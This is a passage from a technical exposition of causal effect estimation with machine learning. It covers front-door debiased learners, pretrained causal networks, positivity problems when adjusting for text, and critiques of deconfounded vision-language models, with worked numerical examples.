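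The smoking data illustrate the first correction. Suppose the outcome model ignores tar and predicts cancer in 14.75% of smokers and 90.25% of non-smokers. The plug-in estimate is then 52.5% whether everyone smokes or nobody does, so smoking seems to have no effect. But among the 20 non-smokers with tar, the model predicts 18.05 cancers, and there were actually 19. These people have a weight of 19 when we simulate universal smoking, so the 0.95 cases the model missed add 18.05 to the total. The non-smokers without tar subtract 0.05, and the smokers' errors cancel. The correction therefore adds 18 cases per 800 people, or 2.25 points, which brings the estimate to the correct 54.75%. The same calculation for a population without smokers gives 50.25%.

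In this example the other two models are exactly right. When all three have errors, the remaining bias is made up of products of those errors, under Jung's conditions. If each model's error shrinks like n^(−1/4), the products shrink like n^(−1/2), and the squared bias like 1/n. With 10,000 records, and ignoring constants, errors of 0.1 in the models leave a bias of about 0.01, whereas a plug-in estimate could be off by about 0.1. The correction matches the accuracy it would have with perfectly known models only if the remaining bias is smaller than the final regression's own error. Like doubly robust estimation, it does not correct a wrong causal graph.

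The second method, the FD-R-Learner, separately estimates the effect of X on M and the effect of M on Y, then multiplies them, as in 0.90 × 0.05 for smoking. It doesn't use probability ratios, so it avoids extreme weights.

Jung compared both learners with a plug-in estimate on simulated data, using boosted decision trees for the fitted models. Both had lower errors as the sample grew, and the plug-in estimate deteriorated quickly when Jung added noise to the fitted models. When some treatments or mediator values became rare, the FD-DR-Learner's estimates varied widely while the FD-R-Learner's stayed stable.

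A case study of American traffic deaths takes a state's seat-belt law as X, belt use as M and the death of an occupant as Y. Both learners estimated that the law lowered the risk in more than 95% of cases. The true effects are unknown, and the causal graph may be wrong because states where drivers already favoured seat belts may have been more likely to pass the law. Drivers' attitudes would then confound X and M unless the covariates capture them.

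The theory covers only a binary treatment and a binary mediator. Z can have many components, but M cannot be an image or a continuous quantity such as an amount of tar. Breum and colleagues allow a mediator with many continuous components, measured repeatedly over time, and avoid estimating its density. They still assume a binary treatment, and they estimate average effects rather than effects for each kind of person.

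### Networks pretrained on simulated causal systems

With all of these methods, an analyst trains new models for each dataset. Researchers train a prior-data fitted network only once, on simulated tables. It then takes a whole new table as input, together with a question about it, and returns a prediction without further training. For causal questions, one training step looks like this:

1. Draw a causal model at random.
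2. Generate a table of observational records from it.
3. Set X in the same causal model and compute the outcome.
4. Train the network to predict that outcome from the table.

The simulator supplies the outcome of the intervention, so the network is trained by ordinary supervised learning, without being given an adjustment formula. With enough training, its prediction approaches an average over all the causal models the simulator can produce, which gives more weight to models that fit the table better.

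The network's estimates therefore depend on which systems the simulator produces. If it produces the two umbrella shops equally often, the network predicts (0.50 + 0.74) / 2 = 0.62 for P(puddles | do(umbrella)), because the shops' diaries look the same. This is wrong for both shops. Ma, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation Models for Causal Inference via Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, prove a general version of this result. If a simulator gives any weight to systems that violate the identification assumptions, the network's estimate is not guaranteed to converge to the true effect, even in systems that satisfy them, unless the errors happen to cancel.

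Their own system, CausalFM, therefore has a separate network for each set of assumptions. Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell (2026), in *Causal Foundation Models*, compare it with two others:

| System | Simulated causal models | What it predicts | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| CausalFM | separate simulators for back-door, front-door and instrumental variables | difference in outcome between treatments | 2.7 million |
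| CausalPFN | back-door only | average outcome under each treatment | 20 million |
| Do-PFN | a mixture, including hidden confounders | distribution of outcomes under each treatment | 7.3 million |

(An instrumental variable affects the treatment and has no other open path to the outcome, like the surgical rota in the kidney stone example.)

Do-PFN's designers included hidden confounders so that the network would report more uncertainty when the data are not enough to determine the answer. *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* (2026) leaves Do-PFN out of its analysis on the grounds that Do-PFN overestimates uncertainty. But this is an overestimate only if we already know there is no hidden confounding. For someone who has only the umbrella diary, the right answer is a range that includes both 0.50 and 0.74.

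According to *Joint Learning of Factual and Counterfactual Worlds for Causal Prior-data Fitted Networks*, Do-PFN and CausalPFN learn from one outcome per simulated person, so noise that affects both of a person's possible outcomes never cancels out. Both networks therefore need more data to learn the effect.

The simulator for the front-door version of CausalFM first generates covariates Z and a hidden confounder U from a random network. Z and U determine the probability of treatment. The mediator M depends on Z, the treatment and noise, but not on U. The outcome is the sum of a function of Z and M, a function of Z and U, and noise. Every simulated table therefore satisfies the front-door conditions. Because the two functions are added, the mediator also has the same effect on the outcome whatever the value of U, which the front-door formula does not require.

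Ma and colleagues tested this version on simulated tables that also satisfied the front-door conditions. The table shows the typical error in the predicted effect for each person, with the standard deviation:

| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| CausalFM | 0.847 ± 0.34 |
| Plug-in, neural networks | 0.889 ± 0.38 |
| Plug-in, linear regression | 1.124 ± 0.28 |
| Do-PFN | 1.274 ± 0.24 |
| Plug-in, random forests | 1.364 ± 0.52 |

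CausalFM's lead over the best plug-in method is small compared with the spread, and the comparison does not include neural mean embeddings or a debiased learner. The plug-in methods may also have been at a disadvantage. Ma and colleagues list the methods' components as models of the mediator, the treatment and the outcome, but describe the outcome model as using only the mediator and the covariates. If the code also left out the treatment, these methods did not block the back-door path from M through X and U to Y. The same omission makes tar look protective in the smoking data.

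The ranking of back-door estimators can change with the test data. On ten tables that Ma and colleagues simulated, CausalFM had an average error of 0.515 and CausalPFN 0.557. On a public benchmark with covariates from 4,802 real people, CausalPFN's error was 0.239, the best conventional method's was 0.519, and CausalFM's was 0.638.

Pretraining cannot establish that the front-door conditions hold. A front-door network's only input is the table, so it must give the same answer for all four causal stories that fit Pearl's smoking records. Training on more simulated systems would not help, because choosing the front-door simulator amounts to assuming the conditions. Ma and colleagues leave that choice to the user's knowledge of the subject. Where the assumptions are in doubt, they recommend a sensitivity analysis, which calculates how much the answer would change if the assumptions failed to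 a given degree.

According to *Temporal Causal Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Panel Data with Learned Reliability Signals* (2026), existing networks of this kind cannot distinguish real effects from confounded associations or flag effects that the data do not identify. Do-PFN's wider uncertainty is a partial exception, but it depends on how common hidden confounders are in the simulator.

One pass through the network replaces much of the usual work, including the choice of an adjustment set. Stith and colleagues present this as an advantage, but it also adds to the risk, because CausalPFN treats every covariate in the table as part of the adjustment set. If the table includes a collider, such as the specialist visit in the hypothetical hospital, the network should converge on the same biased comparison.

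### Evaluations from 2026

Recent evaluations have focused on back-door adjustment, mostly using simulated outcomes so that the true effect is known. Stith and colleagues, one of whom helped develop CausalPFN, tested all three systems on data derived from a job training study. They report that such networks perform as well as or better than leading conventional methods. Their simulated outcomes depend only on recorded covariates, so the data contain no hidden confounding.

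Mourao, Hajage and colleagues (2026), in *Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference*, reached a less favourable conclusion with simulations based on two medical datasets. In one of them, the treatment is an operation on the pancreatic duct, and it lowers the risk of pancreatitis by 6.2 percentage points. They drew 1,000 samples of 200 patients each. They also tested TabPFN, a pretrained network for ordinary prediction, as a component of the standard methods:

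| Method | Average error (points) | 95% intervals that contain the true effect | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 5.9 | 76.8% | 2 |
| Outcome regression, logistic | 0.5 | 94.5% | 3 |
| Outcome regression, TabPFN | 4.3 | 83.9% | 1,380 |
| Inverse propensity weighting, TabPFN | 0.4 | 94.3% | 785 |
| CausalPFN | 3.0 | 76.3% | 1 |

CausalPFN removed only about half of the confounding bias, while a plain logistic regression removed about nine tenths. CausalPFN's intervals were also too narrow, since only 84.7% contained the true effect even after Mourao and colleagues shifted them to remove the bias.

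TabPFN's two results show that a good predictor can still give a poor causal estimate. Mourao and colleagues explain that a learning algorithm may rely too little on the treatment when predicting the outcome, which shrinks the estimated effect towards zero. Fitting a separate model for each treatment reduced TabPFN's error from 4.3 to 3.2 points. Weighting avoids the problem because it uses the network only to predict who gets the treatment.

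In *Does Predictive Performance Translate to Causal Performance?*, Weckstein (2026) used TabPFN and a similar network, Mitra, for the outcome and propensity models in doubly robust estimators. As the samples grew, only these two networks consistently approached the correct interval coverage, while the intervals from conventional methods still missed the true effect too often. But the networks also seemed to memorise which people had received the treatment, and so overfitted the propensity scores.

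## Adjusting for whole documents

When the adjustment set is a document, a network can predict the treatment perfectly without memorising anyone, because the treatment may be part of the document. Suppose an online shop wants to know whether positive rather than negative wording in a review (X) makes readers more likely to buy the product (Y). The rest of the review confounds the comparison, since some kinds of product get more positive reviews and also sell better. An analyst has to extract this confounder from the text, whereas in the tweets from New York and Los Angeles the confounder, gender, was a recorded variable.

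Suppose half of the reviews are about books and half about films. Of the book reviews, 80% are positive, compared with 40% of the film reviews. Readers buy after 30% of book reviews and 10% of film reviews, whatever the wording. Purchases then follow 23.3% of positive reviews and 15% of negative ones, so the rates differ by 8.3 points even though wording has no effect. Adjusting for the type of product gives a purchase rate of 20% for both.

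In practice the analyst doesn't know which properties of a review affect sales. Length, detail and writing quality all might, so to avoid missing any, the analyst may adjust for the whole text using a network's representation of it. A representation of "I loved this book" also contains the word "loved", so the back-door formula requires the purchase rate for negatively worded reviews that contain "loved" and no negative words, but no such reviews exist. *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations* (Gui and Veitch, 2022) describes the same problem for polite and rude emails. The text determines the tone, so the probability of treatment given the full text is always 0 or 1.

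We want the effect of the wording itself, with the review's other properties held fixed, and a simple experiment would not measure that either. If the shop showed each reader a review chosen at random, the positive ones would still be about books more often, and the difference would still be 8.3 points. That difference is the effect of showing people positive reviews, including everything that tends to come with them. Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky (2026) distinguish these two effects in *The Confounder Trap*.

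### How classification error limits positivity

Neubrander and colleagues use a simple bound to detect representations that contain the treatment. Take the documents whose propensity score, given the representation, lies between α and 1 − α. Even the best possible classifier misjudges the treatment of at least a share α of them. If these documents make up a share s of the total, the classifier's overall error rate R is therefore at least αs. Rearranging gives:

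share of documents with propensity between α and 1 − α ≤ R / α

R is the lowest error that any classifier could achieve when identifying positive wording. If R is 1%, at most 0.01 / 0.1 = 10% of the documents have a propensity between 0.1 and 0.9. The share reaches 10% only if all of those documents have a propensity of exactly 0.1 or 0.9 and the rest have a propensity of 0 or 1. Nobody knows R exactly, but the error of an actual classifier on new documents gives an upper limit, up to sampling error.

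The bound can show that positivity fails but not that it holds. An error of 25% could mean that half of the documents have a propensity of 0.5 and the other half have a propensity of 0 or 1.

Error rates can also indicate whether a representation contains too little. Guessing from the product type alone, "positive" for books and "negative" for films, gives a 30% error rate, while always guessing "positive" gives 40%. A representation that allows no better than 35% error has therefore lost some information about the product type, and one that allows 1% error must contain much more than the product type. An error rate of 30% would be inconclusive, because the representation could have lost some of the product information and picked up some of the wording. With real reviews, we also don't know what error rate the true confounders would give.

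### Positivity with many covariates

Positivity can fail even if no single feature determines the treatment. As *A First Course in Causal Inference* explains, adding covariates usually makes it more plausible that we have measured all the confounders, but it also makes the treatment easier to predict.

Suppose that the treated and untreated groups are equally large, and that each covariate is normally distributed with a variance of 1 in both groups. The covariates are independent, and the group means of each are 0.2 apart. With a single covariate, the best classifier is right only 54% of the time. With p covariates, Bayes' rule gives the log odds of treatment as

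0.2 × Σ_j (z_j − midpoint between the two means of covariate j)

In the treated group, this sum has a mean of 0.02p and a standard deviation of 0.2√p. The propensity is between 0.1 and 0.9 when the log odds are between −2.2 and 2.2. As p grows, the mean grows faster than the standard deviation, so most cases end up outside this range:

| Covariates | Mean log odds, treated group | Standard deviation | Accuracy of the best classifier | Propensity between 0.1 and 0.9 |
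|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 62% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 2 | 2 | 84% | 52% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 6.3 | 99.9% | 0.2% |

With 1,000 covariates, the best classifier's error is 0.08%, so the bound implies that at most 0.8% of cases fall in the range. The actual share is 0.2%.

D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, proved a general result of this kind. Many estimators come with guarantees only under strict overlap, which means that every case has a propensity between η and 1 − η for some fixed η above zero. For two equal groups and independent covariates with a variance of 1, strict overlap implies:

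√(Σ_j (difference in means of covariate j)²) ≤ √(1 / (η(1 − η)) − 4)

The right-hand side does not depend on the number of covariates. For η = 0.1 it is 2.67, so the average difference in means can be at most 0.27 with 100 covariates and 0.084 with 1,000. With 178 or more covariates whose means differ by 0.2, some cases must have a propensity below 0.1 or above 0.9, whatever the shape of the distributions. D'Amour and colleagues add that normal covariates with equal variances and different means never satisfy strict overlap, even if there is only one, because extreme values push the propensity arbitrarily close to 0 or 1.

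The limit is looser if the covariates are strongly correlated. If a few underlying factors account for most of the variation, the average difference in means does not have to shrink as covariates are added. Strict overlap can also hold if only a few covariates influence the treatment. This matters for text, because the hundreds of numbers in a typical representation are correlated. But the analyst then has to assume that the treatment depends on only a few factors, and the adjustment is correct only if those factors account for all the confounding.

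### Replacing the text with two predicted outcomes

Gui and Veitch proposed adjusting only for each document's predicted outcome if the wording were positive and its predicted outcome if the wording were negative. Any other differences between reviews with the same two predictions don't matter for sales. In the example, both predictions are 30% for every book review and 10% for every film review. Adjusting for the pair is then the same as adjusting for whether the product is a book or a film, and the propensities are 0.8 and 0.4 rather than 0 and 1.

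The method, called the TI-estimator, fine-tunes a small language model, DistilBERT, to make both predictions. It then estimates the propensity from the two predictions and combines the predictions and the propensity in a doubly robust estimate. Gui and Veitch prove that the confidence intervals are valid in large samples if the errors of the predicted outcomes shrink faster than n^(−1/4).

However, half of the predictions are extrapolations, as in the diary with no umbrellas on dry days. The part of the network that predicts sales under negative wording trains only on negative reviews, so the method works only if that part ignores words like "loved" and uses the rest of the review.

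Gui and Veitch tested the method on 10,685 Amazon reviews of music, with five stars as the treatment and one or two stars as the control. They simulated the outcomes so that the true effect was known to be 0 or 1, using whether the product was a CD as the confounder. Across eight settings, the method's average error ranged from 0.002 to 0.114, compared with 0.076 to 0.563 for outcome regression alone. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect in only 57% to 87% of runs, but those from outcome regression did so in just 0% to 2%.

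They also analysed complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Before adjustment, polite complaints were 3.8 percentage points less likely to get a response within 15 days, but after adjustment, politeness raised the probability by 20 points. They had no experiment to check such a large reversal against.

### Masking the words that define the treatment

Neubrander and colleagues remove the treatment from the text before a network learns to represent the text. Their method is for treatments defined by a list of words, such as positive and negative sentiment words. The simplest version, deletion masking, deletes those words, so "I loved this book" and "I hated this book" both become "I this book".

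Deletion masking preserves positivity provided that, among documents with the same confounders, the remaining text carries no information about the treatment. The propensity given the representation is then an average of the propensities given the confounders, so it cannot be more extreme than they are. In the example, it must lie between 0.4 and 0.8, however detailed the representation is.

A word list will rarely include every clue to a review's sentiment. "I have already ordered a second copy" contains no sentiment word, but it probably comes from a positive review. The theorem applies to such sentences only if we count them as confounders, and positivity given those confounders may already be weak.

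LEACE changes a representation so that no linear classifier can predict a chosen property from it. Applying it to positive wording would restore positivity, but it would also remove the confounders, because a confounder by definition helps to predict the treatment. If the representation in the example consisted only of the product type, LEACE would leave nothing, and the estimate would return to 8.3 points. More generally, LEACE gives the treated and untreated documents the same average on every feature, so a linear adjustment, which corrects for differences between those averages, has nothing to correct.

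Neubrander and colleagues compared the options in 1,000 simulations with topic models, which summarise a document by the share of its words that comes from each of several topics. Two of the 20 topics consisted of treatment and control words, and the other 18 were possible confounders. The true effect was 0.5, and the unadjusted estimate was too high by 0.110. The table shows the bias that remained with each kind of adjustment, and the share of documents with propensities outside 0.1 to 0.9:

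| Representation | Outcome regression | Inverse propensity weighting | Doubly robust | Extreme propensities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 topics | 0.019 | 0.090 | 0.020 | 99.98% |
| All 20 topics after LEACE | 0.110 | 0.110 | 0.110 | 0.02% |
| 18 topics from masked text | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 1.7% |

LEACE produced almost no extreme propensities but removed none of the bias, so good overlap does not show that an adjustment has worked. Outcome regression did fairly well even with all 20 topics, because the simulated outcome was a linear function of the topics, which made linear extrapolation correct. Masking also helped when the analysts assumed the wrong number of topics. In one variant, where documents mixed many topics and the topics spread over many words, the unmasked outcome regression and doubly robust estimates were already accurate and masking did not improve them.

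Neubrander and colleagues replace each sentiment word with a mask token instead of deleting it, because deletion destroys the word order and context that a language model uses. The token can still reveal the treatment, for example if positive reviews contain one listed word and negative reviews none. They therefore train DistilBERT on masked text but apply it to the original text when they estimate the effect. This is meant to keep the network from learning to use words like "loved" as a shortcut, but it doesn't guarantee that, because DistilBERT had already learned from ordinary text what such words mean.

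The network learns to predict the outcome and the treatment from the same representation. Predicting the treatment encourages the network to keep information about confounders. Training also penalizes predicted propensities outside the range 0.1 to 0.9 and adjusts the penalty's strength so that about 90% of documents stay within that range.

The test used Amazon reviews of health and personal care products, combined into one text for each product. Neubrander and colleagues kept about 13,500 texts whose sentiment words were all positive or all negative, and simulated the outcomes from 35 product and usage topics. The table gives results in percentage points for a yes-or-no outcome, over 100 simulations. The typical error (root mean square) includes both bias and random variation:

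| Method | Bias, weak confounding | Bias, strong confounding | Typical error, weak | Typical error, strong | Propensities from 0.1 to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 15.1 | 23.5 | 15.2 | 23.5 | not applicable |
| TextCause | 15.3 | 23.7 | 15.4 | 23.8 | not applicable |
| TI-estimator, extreme propensities dropped | 5.1 | 4.9 | 15.5 | 16.7 | 2% |
| Penalty only | 9.8 | 14.4 | 10.5 | 14.9 | 76–79% |
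| Masking only | 3.6 | 5.2 | 6.1 | 7.1 | 26–27% |
| Masking and penalty | 2.9 | 10.0 | 6.2 | 10.7 | 96–98% |

TextCause, an earlier method, trains a network to predict the outcome but not the treatment, and it removed none of the bias. The TI-estimator had little bias but varied widely between runs, because at least 85% of its propensities were exactly 0 or 1. This may be partly due to the random forest that Neubrander and colleagues used to estimate the propensities, since Gui and Veitch had found that kernel regression usually worked well.

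Most of the improvement came from masking. With strong confounding, adding the penalty doubled the remaining bias, probably because it suppressed information about confounders along with information about the wording. The 96–98% in the last row is weak evidence of positivity, because the penalty trains the network to output propensities in that range. For continuous outcomes, the penalty helped in one setting and hurt in the other, and when confounding was strong, one version of the TI-estimator was slightly more accurate than masking with the penalty.

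The test favours masking in one respect. Neubrander and colleagues extracted the 35 topics from text they had already masked, so the masked words contained no confounding that the rest of the text lacked. In real reviews, the choice between "effective" and "gorgeous" reflects the product as well as the reviewer's opinion.

**Confident and hesitant complaints.** The real-data application returns to the consumer complaints, this time asking whether hedging (words like "maybe") rather than confident wording affects the chance of a timely response. Neubrander and colleagues matched late-answered complaints with similar ones that had received a timely answer, and kept the 4,000 closest pairs:

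| Method | Effect of hedging (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | −3.3 | not given |
| Masking and penalty | −0.6 | −3.5 to 2.3 |
| TextCause | −2.2 | −4.6 to −0.5 |
| TI-estimator, extreme propensities dropped | 0.3 | −7.4 to 7.5 |

The paper concludes that hedging has no effect and cites the agreement between masking and the TI-estimator as support. That agreement is weak evidence, because the TI-estimator's interval also includes effects of 7 points in either direction. The matching also makes late responses half of the sample, so the estimates may not apply to complaints in general.

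### Other remedies for weak positivity

Masking requires a list of words that define the treatment. If the treatment is not in the text, as when a doctor reads a patient's notes and decides on a drug, there may be no words to mask. A long document can still predict the treatment too well, as the 1,000 covariates did in the earlier example.

Zhang and Cai (2025), in *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation*, train a network to keep only the words needed for adjustment. The network predicts the treatment and the outcome from the selected words, with one penalty on the number of words it keeps and another that discourages it from dropping confounders. The second penalty uses the prediction errors. If the selected words contain all the confounding, patients who were unexpectedly likely to get the treatment should not also have unexpectedly good or bad outcomes. Any association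 between the two kinds of error therefore suggests that the selected words are missing some of the confounding.

In a test on intensive-care notes, Zhang and Cai simulated treatments and outcomes from words such as "sepsis" and "shock". The table shows the share of propensities outside 0.03 to 0.97 and the average error of three estimates, compared with two networks that use the full text:

| Method | Extreme propensities | Inverse propensity weighting | Doubly robust | Outcome regression |
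|---|---|---|---|---|
| CausalBERT | 31.0% | 1.39 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| DragonNet | 28.9% | 1.19 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Selected words | 10.7% | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.19 |

Selection improved the two estimates that use propensities. It did not improve outcome regression, which had the smallest errors throughout. However, the 95% intervals from outcome regression contained the true effect in fewer than 20% of runs with each of these three networks, compared with 85% to 90% for the doubly robust estimates.

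Selection does not adjust for any confounding in the discarded words. Zhang and Cai point out that an association between the errors can show that a selection is insufficient, but the absence of an association does not prove that it is sufficient. In their analysis of real patients, selection reduced the share of extreme propensities from 20% to zero. As with LEACE, we can't tell from that figure alone whether the confounders survived.

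*Deconfounding Scores and Representation Learning for Causal Effect Estimation with Weak Overlap* (Clivio, D'Amour and colleagues, 2026) studies deconfounding scores. These are functions of the covariates that can lose information but still give the same effect on the treated as adjusting for all the covariates. Two examples are the propensity score, which keeps everything that predicts the treatment, and a prognostic score, which keeps everything that predicts the outcome without treatment.

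Suppose that only 10 of the 1,000 covariates affect the outcome. The other 990 only help to predict the treatment, so adjusting for the 10 removes all the confounding, and 99.9% of cases then have propensities between 0.1 and 0.9. But if all 1,000 affect the outcome equally, the prognostic score is their sum. The propensity depends on the same sum, so adjusting for the score leaves the share of cases in that range at 0.2%.

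Clivio and colleagues measure weak positivity by the average squared weight of the untreated cases after weighting them to resemble the treated ones. Perfect overlap gives a value of 1. The example gives about 1.5 with 10 covariates and 55 with 100, so 10,000 untreated cases with 100 covariates have an effective sample size of about 180. They prove that replacing the covariates with a representation never raises this measure, and that the bias it introduces has a limit:

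|bias| ≤ √(outcome information lost) × √(reduction in the measure)

Here "outcome information lost" is the average variance of the expected untreated outcome among cases with the same score. A prognostic score loses none of this information, so it introduces no bias. Clivio and colleagues show that, for normally distributed covariates and a family of linear scores, it also gives the best overlap.

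A prognostic score depends on the outcome model, so it misses any confounder that the model misses. The theory also assumes that every case had some chance of remaining untreated given the original covariates. That assumption fails for a full review when its own wording is the treatment. Gui and Veitch's two predictions resemble a prognostic score, but they require the further assumption that the treatment words affect readers only through the perceived tone.

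**Low-dimensional bottlenecks.** In *Structural Causal Bottleneck Models*, Bing, Wahl and Runge (2026) assume that a high-dimensional variable affects others only through a short summary. In their example, rainfall in West Africa may depend on whether the Pacific is in an El Niño or a La Niña phase rather than on the full map of sea temperatures. A confounder then has two summaries, one that influences the treatment and one that influences the outcome. For linear models, they prove that adjusting for either summary gives the right effect. In large samples, adjusting for the outcome summary gives the most precise estimate, followed by the full confounder and then the treatment summary.

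These results assume that the causal graph is known, and the effect estimates also assume that the summaries are known. Adjusting for an estimated summary that contains too much is still valid but less efficient, while missing part of the true summary can leave confounding. The gain in precision also disappears if the rest of the confounder has even small effects of its own. Bing and colleagues therefore recommend adjusting for the full variables unless there is a good reason to assume a bottleneck. They leave open whether networks trained for prediction retain the whole summary, which an analyst using a ready-made text representation would need to know.

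**Changing the population.** The simplest remedy is trimming, which drops cases with extreme propensities. Trimming keeps all the covariates, but unless the treatment has the same effect on everyone, the estimate applies only to the remaining cases, whose treatment was hard to predict. In the example with 100 covariates, trimming at 0.1 and 0.9 keeps about half of the cases, while with 1,000 covariates it keeps 2 in every 1,000. D'Amour and colleagues derived the bound R / α to show this loss of cases, which is why they suggest changing the covariates instead of the sample. If the adjustment set is the full text of the reviews and the treatment is their wording, trimming leaves no cases.

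**Adding experimental data.** Some gaps in observational data result from rules, so collecting more of the same data does not fill them. *Feasible Fusion* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a ride-hailing platform that never uses certain prices or dispatch decisions in certain situations. Preference data for training reward models can have similar gaps. The paper's method fits a model to the platform's records while requiring its predictions to agree with a small randomised experiment. It also learns a representation that groups situations in which the platform never used a treatment with similar ones in which it did.

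On ride-hailing data, the method performed as well as models trained on much more experimental data. But grouping situations can hide differences that affect the outcome, and Du and colleagues show that restoring overlap conflicts with preserving those differences. If the records contain no examples of a treatment in any situation, no representation can help.

An experiment on reviews would have to vary the wording separately from everything else. Tierney, Katta and colleagues (2025), in *A Design-based Solution for Causal Inference with Text*, take an experimental approach, using texts chosen or written so that the property of interest is unrelated to the others. This avoids having to learn a representation of the confounders, but it rules out most existing documents. Changing the words can also change more than the tone. For example, replacing "good" with "flawless" may make a review less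 believable, and the experiment would then measure the combined effect of the changes in tone and believability.

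## Image and language models with dictionaries of confounders

In the studies of reviews and complaints, the analysts chose the treatment and let a network summarise the rest of the text. Designers of some image and language models go further and let the network find the confounders. They want to correct mistakes that arise because certain objects often appear together in training photographs. For example, a captioning network trained on many photographs of people riding horses may write "riding" for a picture of a person driving a horse-drawn carriage.

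Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Visual Commonsense R-CNN*, treat such mistakes as confounding. Their network, VC R-CNN, learns from photographs in which people have outlined and labelled the objects. It takes two objects from a photograph and predicts the class of one (Y) from the image features of the other (X). Other kinds of object serve as the confounders Z. An object detector turns each outlined region into a vector, and averaging the vectors for each class gives a dictionary with one entry per class (80 for MS-COCO). Each entry has a weight P(z) that reflects how common the class is.

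To illustrate the idea, Wang and colleagues applied the back-door formula to the object labels alone. Photographs of toilets rarely include people and often include sinks and bottles. The formula gives more weight to objects that are common elsewhere, such as chairs, which raises the probability of a person.

It is less clear which causal graph would justify the calculation. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the real confounder is often unrecorded, such as the scene being a kitchen, and they use objects like toasters and refrigerators as partial evidence of it. They also consider both X → Y and Y → X meaningful for the same pair of objects. A causal graph allows at most one of these directions, and if Y affects X, setting X leaves Y unchanged.

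### Replacing the back-door sum with one pass

VC R-CNN computes a score f_y(x, z) for each class y and converts the scores to probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates them and divides by their total. The back-door formula would require a separate softmax for every dictionary entry:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(z) softmax_y(f(x, z))

Wang and colleagues avoid this with an approximation called the normalised weighted geometric mean. An ordinary average adds the probabilities after multiplying each by its weight. A geometric mean instead raises each probability to the power of its weight and multiplies the results:

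Π_z softmax_y(f(x, z))^P(z) = exp(Σ_z P(z) f_y(x, z)) / Π_z S(x, z)^P(z)

Here S(x, z) is the total by which the softmax divides. The denominator on the right is the same for every class y, so it cancels when we rescale the results to add up to 1. That leaves

softmax_y(Σ_z P(z) f(x, z))

The network can average the scores first and apply the softmax once. If the score is a sum of one term for x and one for z, W₁x + W₂g(z), the network only has to average g(z) over the dictionary.

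Every step so far is exact, but the result is a geometric mean and the back-door formula asks for an ordinary one. The two agree if the probabilities do not depend on z once x is known. They can also agree by symmetry. In the umbrella example, the odds of puddles are 9 to 1 in rain and 1 to 9 in dry weather, and both kinds of average give 0.5. In the kidney stone data they differ:

| | Back-door formula | Geometric-mean shortcut |
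|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 83.3% | 86.0% |
| Treatment B | 77.9% | 79.3% |
| A's lead (points) | 5.4 | 6.7 |

With two classes, the shortcut's error is approximately

½ p(1 − p)(2p − 1) V

where p is the probability that the shortcut returns and V is the variance of the score across values of z. For treatment A this gives 2.8 points, and the actual error is 2.7. The shortcut is therefore close when the confounder moves the scores only a little, or when p is near 0.5. It can fail badly when one value of the confounder almost settles the outcome. If an outcome has a probability of 99.9% in one half of the population and 10% in the other, the true average is 55%, but the shortcut gives 91%. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work for the approximation and give no limit on its error.

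### Training on the averaged prediction

A more basic problem is that VC R-CNN averages over the dictionary during training, and its loss compares the averaged prediction with the object actually in the photograph. In outcome regression on the kidney stone data, the model is trained on each patient's own stone size, and the analyst averages over stone sizes only afterwards.

The formula requires the averaged dictionary vector to be the same for every photograph. If it is, it adds a constant to each class's score, and the network is an ordinary classifier that predicts Y from X. Trained on the umbrella diary, it would fit 0.74 for umbrella days and 0.26 for the others, whatever the dictionary contained. The equation in the paper has P(y | do(x)) on the left, but minimising this loss leads to the observational predictor.

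In the actual network, the averaged vector varies because VC R-CNN also uses attention, which compares a query vector with every dictionary entry and gives the best matches the most weight. Wang and colleagues interpret the entries with high weights as the confounders for that pair of objects. However, the query comes from the features of Y, the object whose class the network must predict. The loss rewards any choice of entries that helps identify Y, whether or not they are confounders.

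One of Wang and colleagues' own experiments separates the attention from the averaging. They added the learned features to a captioning system and to a system that answers questions about images. The captioning score, CIDEr-D, measures similarity to captions written by people:

| How the added features were trained | Captioning score | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting nearby objects, no dictionary | 128.6 | 67.4% |
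| Dictionary weighted by P(z) only | 128.9 | 67.2% |
| Random dictionary | 127.5 | 66.9% |
| Dictionary with attention | 131.6 | 67.7% |

The variant in the second row is closest to the back-door formula, and it performs about as well as ordinary prediction of nearby objects. Performance improves only with attention, which is not part of the formula.

### DeVLBERT and the missing X

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *DeVLBert*, extended the method to photographs with captions. They started from ViLBERT, a network that learns by filling in hidden words and image regions, and added a prediction task that uses two dictionaries, one of 1,600 object classes and the other of 156 nouns. In their training data, when a caption contains "instrument", the detector finds a shirt in the photograph 5.98% of the time. Their adjustment lowers this probability to 3.10%, on the reasoning that people wear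 shirts and also play instruments.

Zhang and colleagues tried four designs and chose one in which the final prediction uses only the weighted dictionary entries. They dropped the term for X because each of the network's internal vectors already mixes information about X and Y. But without X, the back-door formula reduces to Σ_z P(y | z) P(z), which equals P(y). In the kidney stone data, it would predict the overall success rate of 80.3% for both treatments. DeVLBERT's predictions still vary from one input to another, but only because the input determines the attention weights.

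The DeVLBERT paper says that its goal is to learn representations that work on new data, "not performing theoretically causal inference". By that standard, the reported results were good. The main test was image retrieval, or finding the photograph that matches a caption. DeVLBERT ranked the right photograph first in 61.6% of cases, compared with 58.2% for ViLBERT. Without further training for retrieval, the figures were 36.0% and 31.9%.

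### The comparison with equal training

In *Critical Analysis of Deconfounded Pretraining to Improve Visio-Linguistic Models*, Cornille, Laenen and Moens (2022) examined both the mathematics and the results. They first wrote out the causal model that the dictionaries imply, in which each class of object is a separate variable that is either present or absent. With two confounders, a rain cloud and a sprinkler, the back-door formula averages over four combinations: both present, neither present, only the cloud, or only the sprinkler. VC R-CNN and DeVLBERT have just two terms, one for each object. With c confounders, the formula averages over 2^c combinations, while the networks have c terms.

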